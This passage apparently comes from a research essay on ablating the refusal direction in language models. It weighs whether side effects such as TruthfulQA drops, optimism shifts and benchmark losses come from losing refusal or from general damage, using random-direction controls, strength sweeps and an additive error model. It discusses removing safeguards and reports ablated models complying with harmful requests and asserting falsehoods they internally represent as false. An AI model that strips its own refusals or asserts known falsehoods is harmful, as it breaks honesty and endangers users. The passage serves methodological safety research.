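Son and colleagues only added the two directions and saw refusals generally increase; they did not remove either one. When Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction, their models still declined many requests for other reasons. Much of the ability to decline therefore remains after removal.

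The way TruthfulQA produces its scores could also exaggerate a small change. Under the settings that Arditi and colleagues used, the model does not write an answer. The score for each question is the share of probability that it gives to the true answers on a fixed list:

S = P(true answers) / [P(true answers) + P(false answers)].

If the true answers have a combined probability of 0.060 and the false ones 0.040, then S, the true answers' share of the total, is 60%. If ablation changes these to 0.057 and 0.043, S is 57%. A shift of this size on every question would lower the TruthfulQA score by a typical amount, even if the model's most likely answer never changed. The test also presented the questions without the usual chat template, so its results may not match what a user would see.

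Multiple-choice tests can also miss changes caused by ablation. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), removing the refusal direction hardly affected the probability of the correct letter on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, but it lowered a measure of refusal when the model could answer freely. To find out whether ablated models assert more falsehoods, researchers should have the models write out their answers, and separately test whether true and false statements can still be told apart from the models' activations.

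An analysis from July 2026 attempted this and reported that ablated models still represented the truth internally but in some cases asserted more falsehoods. An online forum automatically rejected the analysis under its rule against text written or edited with language models. The analysis should not count as evidence for any of the explanations until someone repeats the experiment.

### Separating lost refusal from damage

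Deleting any direction might have caused the shift in optimism and the drop on TruthfulQA, so neither result shows by itself whether losing refusal was the cause. The simplest control is to ablate a random direction, which in a large model will be almost perpendicular to the refusal direction. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and a fixed one is typically about 1/√d, or 0.02 when d is 2,500. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) measured similarities of about this size in Qwen3-4B, and intervening along random directions had no systematic effect on how often the model declined to answer.

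Random ablation usually doesn't affect refusal. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) removed up to ten random directions from Qwen3 8B and 14B without changing their refusal rates. But in the smaller Qwen3 1.7B, removing random directions raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 22% to 45%.

Outside refusal, the effects of ablation can be much less specific to the refusal direction. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* measures how much more often a model claims its own answers than answers that someone else began for it. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the refusal direction shrank this gap by 27.7 points, while removing a random direction shrank it by 16.7 points on average. In Qwen3-8B, the reductions were 23.5 and 17.0 points. Removing a random direction therefore produced more than half the reduction seen after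 removing the refusal direction. MMLU scores did not reveal this effect, since random ablation changed them by less than half a point in both models.

A random direction is still a weak control. It typically carries only a small part of an activation, so removing it may disturb the model less than removing the refusal direction. Frank's controls included directions for sentiment and formality, which are fairer comparisons because the model presumably uses them for something. Fafuła had no such control, so we cannot tell from his results how much of the optimism is specific to the refusal direction.

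If losing refusal causes an effect, independently ablated copies of the same model that comply equally often should show that effect at about the same size. An effect that varies widely between such copies probably comes from other information that each edit deleted. *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, a community comparison of 12 ablated versions of one model, includes two versions with similar harmful compliance, at 72.5% and 76.3%. One lost 0.2 points on MMLU-Pro and the other lost 6.2, a difference that losing refusal can hardly explain.

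TruthfulQA scores vary less in this comparison, falling 4.2 points in one version and 6.3 in another. The version that lost 6.3 points scored higher than the original on GSM8K, so general damage does not explain its TruthfulQA loss well. Results for Qwen2.5-7B also vary between research groups. Standard ablation lowered its score by 4.4 points in Wollschläger and colleagues' test but by 2.7 in Kabir and Tiganj's.

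Researchers can also vary the strength of the edit by removing only a fraction of the component along r. A side effect that grows as refusals disappear and then levels off is probably related to refusal. If it keeps growing after the refusals are gone, it more likely comes from damage to the model. Refusal loss and damage can appear at quite different strengths. In Frank's sweep on Qwen3-8B, most refusals persisted at the lowest strength he tried, they were gone at a middle strength, and the text became less coherent at the highest.

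*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Task performance fell by 1% to 4% at answer rates comparable to those of the best general-purpose models. At an answer rate of 93%, it fell by 14% on military tasks and 5.6% on general ones. The losses also varied between military tasks. One edited version, which still refused about half of the requests used to calibrate the edit, performed almost the same on one task but 16.2% worse on another.

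Some damage may come from setting the component along r to zero, which might be an unusual value for the model. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the average harmless request (1, 1) has a component of 1.4 along r, so ablation moves harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Setting the component to 1.4 for every request would erase the difference between the two kinds while leaving the average harmless request in place. If a side effect disappeared under this edit, the displacement would have caused it. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes an extreme case, in which ordinary ablation made one model produce nonsense. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports a milder effect: four reasoning models generally scored lower on difficult harmless problems after ablation.

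### How large a side effect the comparison can tolerate

Whether a side effect spoils the comparison depends on its size relative to the difference that researchers want to explain. Let O, A and H be the scores of the original, ablated and harmfully trained models on some test. Suppose that losing refusal changes the score by R, the edit's off-target effect is e, and learning from harmful data adds L. If these effects are additive and both altered models have lost refusal equally, then

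A = O + R + e and H = O + R + L, so H − A = L − e.

The comparison is therefore wrong by e. Researchers cannot observe e directly, but if it has the same sign as R, it lies between zero and A − O, and the learned effect L lies between H − A and H − O.

In the earlier invented example of volunteered harm, the original model scored 1%, the ablated one 3% and the harmfully trained one 20%. The learned effect is between 17 and 19 points, so ablation's side effect hardly matters. Now suppose that harmful training raised Gemma's bets on a rise by 15 points. Ablation alone raised them by 12.2, so the learned part could be anything from 2.8 to 15 points. We would still have some evidence that the model had learned something, but we couldn't tell how much.

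Off-target effects of ablation matter most when the measured differences are small. In Halloran's two distilled models, TruthfulQA error rates were less than one point lower after ablation than after harmful fine-tuning, so an off-target effect of one point could reverse the result. In Sosis and colleagues' tests, an ablated Qwen3.5 volunteered some harm, but without the original model's rate, even the range of ablation's effect is unknown.

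If R and e have opposite signs, e can be larger than A − O, and an ablated model may score the same as the original because the two effects cancel out. The range is then unreliable, and only the additional controls can help. A correction from one model also cannot be assumed to apply to another, since Gemma's and Qwen's confidence shifted in opposite directions.

Repeated ablations help test whether a difference is large enough to attribute to harmful training. Suppose a harmfully trained copy of Gemma 4 12B lost 12 points on TruthfulQA. The two ablated versions lost 4.2 and 6.3 points, so subtracting their losses would leave 7.8 or 5.7 points, and either result would point to an additional loss from harmful training. If the copy had lost only 6 points, the remainder would be 1.8 or −0.3, and the conclusion would depend on which ablated version the researcher downloaded.
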